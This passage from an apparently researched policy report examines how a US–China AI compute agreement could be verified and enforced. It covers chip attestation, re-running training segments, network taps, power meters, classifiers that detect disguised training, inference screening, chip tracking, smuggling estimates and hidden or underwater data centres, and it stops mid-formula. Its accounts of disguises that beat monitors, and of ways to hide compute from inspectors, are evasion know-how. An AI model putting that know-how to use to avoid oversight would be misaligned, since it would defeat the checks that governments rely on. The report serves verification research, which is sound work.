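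SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, is less pessimistic about secret violations. It concludes that verification deters militarily significant ones but has little effect on states that stretch limits slightly or interpret ambiguous terms in their own favour. An AI agreement would contain many such terms. For example, a developer might split one training run into two and claim that neither crosses the threshold. Inspectors could observe this without being able to call it a breach.

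If inspectors did prove a serious violation, other states could respond in several ways.

| Response | Who would carry it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resume or expand training | The other party and its AI companies | Restarts the race |
| Cut off chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access | The United States and allies such as Japan and the Netherlands | Much is already restricted |
| Impose trade and financial sanctions | A group of large economies | Also hurts the countries that impose them |
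| Require the violator to close the site and delete the model | The violator, with inspectors watching | Secret copies may survive |
| Sabotage or attack data centres | The other party's armed forces or intelligence services | Could start a war between nuclear powers |

Most of these measures would raise L. Closing the site and deleting the model would also reduce G, because the violator would not keep what it had gained. If G is very large, this could matter more than a fine or a tariff, but it depends on catching the project early enough.

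The United States could not threaten China with export controls that it already enforces. A deal that allowed China to buy more advanced chips in regular instalments would give China something to lose, and the United States could stop the next delivery without anyone else's approval. But the chips already delivered would add to what China could use in a secret project, so the verifier would have to track them well.

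China would also have to be able to penalize American violations. If an American company trained a forbidden model with its government's help, China could resume its own training or restrict exports of materials such as rare earths. China has less control than the United States over the supply of advanced chips, so it might ask for other guarantees before signing.

Neither government could count on the UN Security Council, because the other can veto its decisions. A joint inspection body could establish the facts of an AI violation but would have to leave the response to the injured party and its allies. An ally that exports a lot to China might hesitate, because it would be sure to lose trade by responding to a violation that may not threaten it directly.

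War on the Rocks therefore proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. This makes punishment more likely and the response faster. The 2015 Iran deal went further by letting a participant trigger the return of UN sanctions through a procedure that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. An AI agreement could similarly stop chip deliveries automatically unless the parties jointly decided to continue them.

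Automatic penalties need strong evidence, because a mistake would mean punishing a state that had complied. Milder responses, such as asking for an explanation, can rest on weaker evidence. Milburn and Watman thought that the other side's answers would themselves be evidence. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the United States could threaten to abandon its own restraint in the same area of the treaty.

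## Can chips in declared data centres be checked?

Before a government stops chip deliveries or threatens to restart an AI race, it needs evidence that its allies will accept. At a declared data centre, the verifier knows where the chips are and can attach equipment to them. The verifier must establish three of the four claims in compute accounting: that the state has truthfully described how it uses the chips, that the rules allow those uses, and that the chips were not used for anything unreported.

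Several methods can test these claims, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how well some of them work. Almost all of their experiments used one chip, a few linked chips or simulated data, so they are better evidence that a method can work than of how it would perform across thousands of chips.

In the running example, suppose a Chinese developer declares a training run of the size worked out earlier, using 5,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

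### Chips that sign their own records

Every AI chip runs basic software that starts it up and controls what other programs can do. With secure boot, the chip will not start unless this software carries an approved digital signature. The chip's vendor normally gives this approval, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give it instead. If both governments have vetted the software, and the chip will start only with this software, they can use it to record what the chip does.

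When loading a job, the developer would declare whether it is for training or serving, and where in the chips' memory the weights and data will be. The approved software would compare this declaration with the code and with how data move as the job runs. It would then issue a certificate confirming, for example, that a certain program and dataset produced a certain model. The certificate would be signed with a key that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite. The software must do this for every job, or the developer could leave out jobs it wanted to hide. An open-source tool already produces a limited version of these certificates, but a system for producing complete records has only been outlined.

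Signed records could in principle cover all three claims, but they depend on the chip's security, which has a mixed history. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's equivalent technologies. Some products have improved. For instance, publicly known ways of breaking into an iPhone now work only on phones with software several years out of date. But leading AI chips lack a separate area reserved for security functions, which specialists interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended. Chipmakers are also reluctant to give up speed for security.

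Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

American inspectors could take a random sample of Huawei's chips, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would then need to check that the scans show only what is in the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Vetting the software may be easier, because the program that keeps different jobs on a computer apart can be as short as tens of thousands of lines, compared with millions for the Linux operating system.

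### Re-running parts of a training run

A verifier that does not trust the developer's chips can repeat some of the work on chips it does trust. Yonadav Shavit proposed this for AI agreements in 2023. In his scheme, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps enough information about each training run to show inspectors how those weights were produced. The scheme builds on "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues published in 2021.

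*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the work of scientists who train models, follows the same idea. The scientist divides the training run into segments with a fixed number of weight updates each, saves the weights at every boundary as a checkpoint, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoints. A random draw then selects the segments to check. The draw uses a number that did not exist when the fingerprint was published, so nobody could have prepared only the segments that would be checked. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a selected segment, repeats the updates on the same data, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. If the scientist trained the segment as claimed, the two match except for tiny rounding differences.

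Suppose that the Chinese developer's run has 10,000 segments and that 1 per cent of them are false. Re-running 300 segments chosen at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. This requires about 3 per cent of the original computation, which would occupy 150 chips for as long as the original run. Those chips would have to be in a cluster that both sides had secured.

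The verifier can get more from the same effort by choosing segments carefully. Proof of learning prioritises the parts of a run where the weights changed most. *ReplayAudit* (2026), designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, uses sealed measurements from each step to group the steps, then samples randomly from every group.

A developer might be able to construct checkpoints that pass re-running without having done the declared work, and Baker and colleagues regard tests for deceptive code and data as unfinished research. Re-running also doesn't show what else the chips did. If the developer carried out the declared run honestly and used spare capacity for a secret one, every segment would still match.

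### Reading the traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. A network tap copies some of this traffic, and the verifier checks whether it fits the declared job. These checks can reveal falsely described jobs and large unreported jobs on chips the verifier already knows about.

How much a tap reveals depends on where it is placed. Tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign connecting hardware that is proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps between servers or racks are easier to add, but they miss traffic between chips inside the same server or rack. Baker and colleagues think these taps may work better as a supplement to re-running than as an independent guarantee. The verifier must also be able to read the data, so a developer that encrypts traffic to protect its weights from theft has to share the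 key.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of a cluster to record all traffic in and out. The gateway combines active taps, which handle the traffic electronically, with passive ones. A passive tap can be as simple as a piece of glass that splits the light in an optical fibre, so that each side gets a copy without trusting the other's electronics. The design is schematic, and another method, such as re-running the declared job, is still needed to show that the job would have produced the recorded traffic.

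### What a power meter can rule out

A chip uses energy for every operation, so a verifier can use a meter on its power cable to work out an upper limit on how much work it could have done. The verifier can own the meter, and no reading has to pass through the developer's hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than their declared jobs need, and patterns of power use that do not fit the job.

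Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. In slightly simplified symbols, the energy a chip uses is

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each operation takes, and E₀ is the energy the chip would use anyway. The verifier measures E and, if other methods have confirmed the declared job, knows C_d, but it does not know r_d exactly. On an Nvidia A100, an operation in one common number format took between 1.1 and 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier has to accept the higher figure because an honest job might need it. If the job needed only the lower figure, the difference could power about two hidden operations for each declared one, if each hidden operation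 used the least energy the researchers measured.

A cheat cannot use all of this spare energy, because the hidden work must also fit into the time the declared job leaves free. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter could miss up to 1.16 "machines" of hidden work, where one machine is the most work the chip could do in the period at the declared format's top speed. This worst case may not be achievable, but they built cheating runs that used the same energy as honest ones and did up to 0.41 machines of hidden work.

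The limit falls as the verifier learns more, and each row of this table adds to those above it.

| What the verifier can establish | Hidden work it cannot rule out, in machines |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared job | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared job needs, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden work needs as much energy as the language-model work the researchers measured | 0.071 |
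| That the chip was in active use throughout | 0.059 |

So re-running the declared work confirms that it took place and also makes the meter more useful. But the second row applies only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the developer's chip during the work. No method of finding this out is ready for use, and without that information the limit stays at about 1.

The 5,000 chips in the example could perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to the whole site, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, the limit of 0.41 machines would leave room for about 1.6 × 10^25 hidden operations, enough for a second training run above the threshold. The limit of 0.059 would leave room for about 2.3 × 10^24, well below half the threshold, the level at which a cautious verifier would start to worry. But the limit is a share of the site's capacity, so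 the room for hidden work grows with the site. At around 11,000 chips, even 0.059 would leave room for half the threshold. As data centres grow, meters would therefore have to become more precise, or verifiers would have to rely more on other methods.

### Telling training from serving

A workload classifier identifies what kind of job a chip is doing, such as training a model or serving it to users. Only training includes a stage in which the chip updates the model's weights, and this stage has a detectable effect on the chip's power use.

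Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. When they tested the classifier on each family without training it on examples from that family, it caught 92 per cent on average, but less than 90 per cent for five families and 43 per cent for the hardest. These results assume that the chip's owner cannot falsify the readings. A government that controls the chips might well be able to, and the hardware needed to prevent this does not exist yet.

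Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training. A version of the classifier trained on some disguises detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four, even when the disguise was not one it had been trained on. The fourth mixed small training updates into ordinary serving, and the classifier detected between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. Since the researchers designed the rule with that disguise in mind, the lower figures are a better guide to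 how the classifier would handle a new disguise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that the owner had declared and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a program to recognise forbidden training. This removes the need to foresee every disguise. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards, and he did not test an owner who adjusted the disguise in response to the monitor.

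The weak point is the original recording. If inspectors forget to include a legitimate job, the alarm sounds constantly and they soon notice the mistake. But if the owner slips forbidden training into the recording, the monitor may stay quiet while that training continues. Inspectors can occasionally run some known training to confirm the alarm still works, but Kimpson found that this would not expose every corrupted recording. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the chip while making the recording.

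| | Measurement | Ordinary work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson | Probe, compared with declared work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |

Fitting a probe to every chip would take a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on a whole facility might be enough. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. The researchers adapted a sonar method that can follow such a rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised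 training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of observations.

Only one of the eight disguises tested could hide training from the method, and only in its extreme form. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the developer also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model with this disguise. The meter detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

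A reliable classifier would be extremely valuable in an agreement that banned large training runs. In the running example, both countries are allowed to train, so it helps mainly when a state has claimed that its chips were doing something else.

### Screening what people ask a model

Another kind of classifier screens what users ask a finished model and what it answers. For example, an agreement might require developers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and a developer could do this by running such a classifier on every exchange. The verifier would have to confirm that the classifier runs all the time and for every user.

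The verifier could open ordinary accounts and send forbidden requests, but a developer that recognised those accounts could screen only them. The kind of gateway described above would allow a stronger test. The gateway stores a fingerprint of every request and answer. Later, the verifier picks some of these exchanges at random, and the developer sends the originals to a trusted computer. That computer checks that they match the fingerprints, reruns the model and the screening program, and reports whether the answer should have been sent.

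If 300 random exchanges all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all exchanges escaped the screening. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that means up to a million a day could still have escaped. If the verifier checks 10,000 exchanges and all pass, that limit falls to about 30,000.

These checks show that the program ran, but someone still has to test how well it recognises dangerous requests. They also cover only the traffic that crosses the gateway. A copy of the same model on undeclared chips, or a model the verifier doesn't know about, could answer any question without screening, and the declared site's records would still be perfect.

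### Seals, cameras and 300 chips

A power meter is of little use if the developer can disconnect it unnoticed. Baker and colleagues would put the monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures, which show marks if anyone opens them, and have inspectors examine a random sample. Cameras can record anyone moving chips or interfering with equipment between visits. The IAEA already uses tamper-evident cameras in nuclear plants, and most data centres have ordinary security cameras. The agency also checks nuclear plants against their design drawings during construction, and the same practice could reveal a hidden room in a data centre. These methods are therefore among the most familiar parts of a verification regime, although engineers still have to design suitable enclosures for AI servers. The enclosures cannot reveal changes to software, or to a chip altered before it was enclosed.

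Inspectors could also verify a physical limit on what a site can do. Scher notes that large training runs need thousands of chips with fast connections. A data centre that only serves models could connect its chips in groups of around a hundred, with links between groups so slow that a large training run would take perhaps 100 times as long. Inspectors would examine cables instead of code or weights, which makes the method attractive to a state with secrets to protect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes versions in which the hardware itself fixes the size of each group or caps the number of connected chips. These limits don't help at a site where the state openly trains large models.

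Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips has been altered, and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability r, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

P = 1 − (1 − f r)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered and inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 95 per cent, of exposing at least one. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 works almost as well for a million chips as for 20,000.

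| Share of chips altered | Chance that an inspection recognises an altered chip | Chance that 300 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |

Recognising tampering is the hard part. An inspector may notice a broken seal nearly every time but almost never notice an altered circuit. Stripping and scanning the chips would make tampering easier to detect, but it would destroy 300 H100s worth about $9 million.

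Inspectors must also draw the sample at random from all the chips. Suppose a state has 100 halls of equal size and puts all its altered chips in one of them. If inspectors choose ten halls at random and examine 30 chips in each, they still inspect 300 chips, but they have only a 10 per cent chance of entering the hall with the altered chips.

Whether ruling out 1 per cent is enough depends on what those chips could do. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, which could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak, and more than 10^25 in a year. Inspectors would therefore need to return several times a year and check a new sample each time.

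### One false record, seven tests

Suppose the Chinese developer's declaration is false, and only 3,000 of the 5,000 chips trained the declared model while the other 2,000 secretly trained a different one. In 90 days, those 2,000 chips performed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold but above half of it, the level at which the verifier starts looking. If every mechanism worked as its designers intend, the verifier would find the following.

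| Test | Finding |
|---|---|
| Count of chips and seals | Consistent: 5,000 chips, seals intact |
| Power meter | Consistent: the site uses as much power as 5,000 busy chips |
| Workload classifier | Consistent: every chip is training |
| Re-running segments, by result | Consistent: the weights match |
| Re-running segments, by time | Conflict: the work needs only 60 per cent of the declared chip-hours |
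| Network taps | Conflict: 2,000 chips never exchange data with the other 3,000 |
| Signed records | Conflict: the weights on 2,000 chips match no declared checkpoint |

The developer could try to avoid these conflicts by telling a different story. If it said the 2,000 chips were idle, the timing would make sense, but the power meter would show far too much energy use. If it said they were serving a chatbot, it could explain the power, but the workload classifier would indicate training. It would also need to produce millions of questions and answers that a trusted computer could reproduce.

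It might do better to admit that 5,000 chips were doing work that 3,000 could have done, and blame faulty equipment. Real clusters do lose time this way. Kimpson and colleagues cite cases in which overheating chips or congested networks cut training speed by tens of per cent, though for hours at most. In other cases they cite, one slow component held up an entire job. A discrepancy of a few per cent would be little evidence of cheating, but one of 40 per cent that lasted three months would justify visiting the site and closely inspecting the 2,000 surplus chips.

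A smaller lie is harder to catch. If only 100 chips had trained a second model, the timing would differ by 2 per cent, and both the meter and the taps might not detect it. But those chips would need more than a year to perform even 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Who is building and breaking these tools

In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. Philanthropic funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices to monitor AI chips, and another $2–10 million for related hardware was on its way. The UK AI Security Institute had also run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined that used confidential computing to test a model for safety.

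The 2026 experiments are a clear advance on this, and outsiders can build on them. Gargiulo and Kulp released their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari published their code and asked other researchers to try to defeat it. Amodo Design, a company that hosts chips fitted with sensors for security research, provided the H200 for both probe studies. But the field is still small. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp, who helped write the RAND paper that proposed many of these mechanisms, also co-wrote three of the five measurement studies. Most of the people inventing disguises also built the detectors. An intelligence service with its own chips and several years to prepare would be a much harder test for those detectors.

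In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up this work. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published the recommendations in August 2026, and verification is one of their seven areas for action. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI development would be worthwhile, and they looked for policies that would do little harm if the feared dangers never arrived. They think a government that has not prepared will be unable to slow development in the way they favour, even if it later decides it must. Their argument should appeal to people who doubt that any agreement is close, since the research would give governments another option without committing them to a treaty.

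Manufacturing the taps and sensors would come after the research and could take a long time. The most precise versions need one device for each chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. Fitting one sensor to each rack of servers would require far fewer devices but would leave the verifier with a larger margin of error.

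## Could a state hide enough chips?

A verifier can attach a seal, tap or power meter only to a chip it knows about. The fourth claim in compute accounting, that a state has no unreported data centres, concerns the chips it doesn't know about. A state could fill a hidden data centre with new chips that it diverted before anyone registered them, or with chips that it already owned when it signed the agreement and left out of its declaration.

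In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. They found that the proposals focus more on chips already under inspection than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less compute, because small data centres look much like other buildings.

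### A few firms make the parts

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at scale for the leading chips. HBM is stacked memory that feeds data to a processor fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into one unit.

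A verifier could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. The factory would give each processor a serial number, and the companies that test it, package it and build it into a server would add to its record. Inspectors would then find the chip in the data centre. They could also compare the companies' records. If each AI chip needs five stacks of memory, for instance, a packaging plant that received a million stacks should be able to account for about 200,000 chips, including faulty ones.

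Koopmanschap and Barten would also block most transfers of chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the monitored system, and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They judge these measures technically sufficient today, because a factory for frontier chips would be too big and complex to build in secret. But they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's work.

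Those omissions matter a lot in the running example. Most of the key factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so an agreement between the United States and China would not by itself give inspectors access to them. China would also have to accept the records of a Taiwanese company as evidence about American chips. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

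Even a factory that appears honest could hide working chips by overstating how many were faulty. If it started a million AI chips in a year and reported that 40 per cent were faulty when the true figure was 35 per cent, 50,000 working chips would be missing from the records. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

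US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls have since loosened in part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in mid-March 2026 that the company would restart production of the H200 for Chinese customers, according to the Institute for Progress. US agencies still have to license the sales and must refuse any that would take chips away from American buyers. Chinese companies had ordered few H200s by November, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Nvidia's newer chips remained off limits.

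Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China despite export controls. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

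Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

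Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces as part of its estimate for 2024. Epoch AI based much of its dealer calculation on the CNAS method, and a later ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS total.

Investigators have found some of this trade by comparing ordinary records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data to identify three likely routes, including direct purchases by universities. These methods worked partly because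 selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese officials and buyers had little reason to falsify their paperwork. A government hiding chips from a treaty partner would have a strong reason to falsify its records.

Uncertainty about past smuggling would also be a problem on the first day of an agreement, when China would declare its chips and American analysts would have to decide whether the number was plausible. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 hidden clusters of 10,000 each. American intelligence agencies may know more than the public does, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

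### Checking where a chip is

The simplest location check is a visit. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but this is unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. In another case, a $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still lists those chips among the ones allegedly smuggled.

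A chip could also report its position electronically. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply shows very little about the chip's location, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

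This would help with export controls, where the question is often which country a chip is in. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip had not gone to Beijing. In the running example, however, both countries may own the chips, and the verifier needs to know whether a chip is in a declared data centre or a hidden one 50 kilometres away. The timing is too coarse to distinguish the two unless there are trusted servers inside the declared sites. The method also fails if the state extracts a chip's key and uses it to respond from another machine, and it doesn't cover older chips that lack the feature.

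Random visits could fill part of the gap. The verifier would pick serial numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips within a few hours, before the state could bring them back from somewhere else. If the state had removed 1 per cent of the registered chips, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, by the sampling formula used earlier for altered chips. In a country with a million registered chips, that 1 per cent would be 10,000, enough for a sizeable hidden cluster. The visits would not detect chips that were never registered.

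### When China makes its own chips

Huawei's AI chips don't depend on TSMC's current production or ASML's best machines, so records from Taiwan and the Netherlands are of little use for counting them. A verifier would need access to Chinese chip factories, memory plants and packaging lines. China might agree to this only if it got similar access to the suppliers of American companies.

For now, memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is set to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it "virtually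 impossible" for Huawei to catch up.

A gap that large is decisive in an open race but matters much less for a secret project, which needs only a certain number of chips. If Nvidia produced 20 million H100-equivalents in 2028 (an invented figure) and Huawei produced 1 per cent as many, Huawei would make 200,000. Diverting one in twenty of those would supply a hidden cluster of 10,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia already holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eight such clusters.

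A cluster of Huawei chips would be harder to hide than one with the same computing capacity built from the newest American chips, because it would need more than twice as much electricity and cooling. The Inner Mongolian site has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 21 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts for almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or about 8 megawatts for every 10,000.

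### Are the untraced chips missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owned them. This leaves about 4.5 million without a named owner. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China as a whole and the other 3.36 million to a mixed group of other owners. (The "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its totals.)

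Most of the 4.5 million chips are probably not hidden, but outsiders have not worked out how many each owner has. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the mixed group includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data centres, as well as government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

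Even that million may reflect flaws in the data more than secret projects. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded the correction of an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle's name and once in the mixed group. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents to the group.

Epoch AI's ownership figures, however, do not record which country chips are in, and a company that rents them out may keep its customers secret. Smuggled chips also had a legitimate first buyer, so some of those in China may appear in the figures under another owner's name. The untraced remainder is therefore neither an estimate of the number of hidden chips nor an upper limit on it. Even if it were an upper limit, it would rule out little, because a million chips would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

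The 15 per cent figure is also out of date. Epoch AI's database of large data centres started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 99 sites worldwide. Its *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage tripled in about a year because researchers searched more places, which suggests that many of the missing sites were never hard to find. The database also favours large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It was not designed to measure how well a verifier could find a data centre that its owner wanted to hide.

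### What satellites and electricity records can find

Epoch AI recognises data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together. Its researchers usually start with a clue such as a news story, a building permit or a rumour about a particular county. A verifier looking for a secret site might have no such clue and would then have to search whole regions.

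Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their conclusion rests on one test of an image-recognition program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit may be lower than 10. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they might also find smaller sites.

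Detection should get harder below about this size because large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What the cooling looks like from outside | Known data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335–1,325 |
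| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, common on mid-size buildings | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

Some large data centres are hard to recognise even when nobody has disguised them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

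Electricity records offer a second way to search, but other sites, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use a lot of power day and night. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. The verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which in China would mean the cooperation of the state under suspicion. A site with its own generators may not appear in the records at all. If the site is underground, sensors could pick up vibrations from its cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

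All these estimates are less reliable when a state is trying to hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

### A data centre under the sea

A state that wanted to avoid detection by satellite might put its chips under water, where the sea would hide and cool them. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser examined whether this would work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They reviewed existing underwater data centres, worked out what a project of that size would need, and roughly calculated how far its heat and sound would travel, but they took no measurements at a real site.

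Power and cooling would be manageable. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable can deliver. It would also need about 75 to 100 sealed pods, covering 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Some faults require a technician to clean or reconnect a fibre-optic connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Microsoft's experimental underwater data centre had very few server failures in two years, but it contained no AI chips, and its operators couldn't repair broken servers until they raised the capsule. Teague and colleagues think a determined state could install enough spare equipment to work around the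 faults, but that this would take a lot of money and time.

Heat would probably not give the site away. The warming of the water is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

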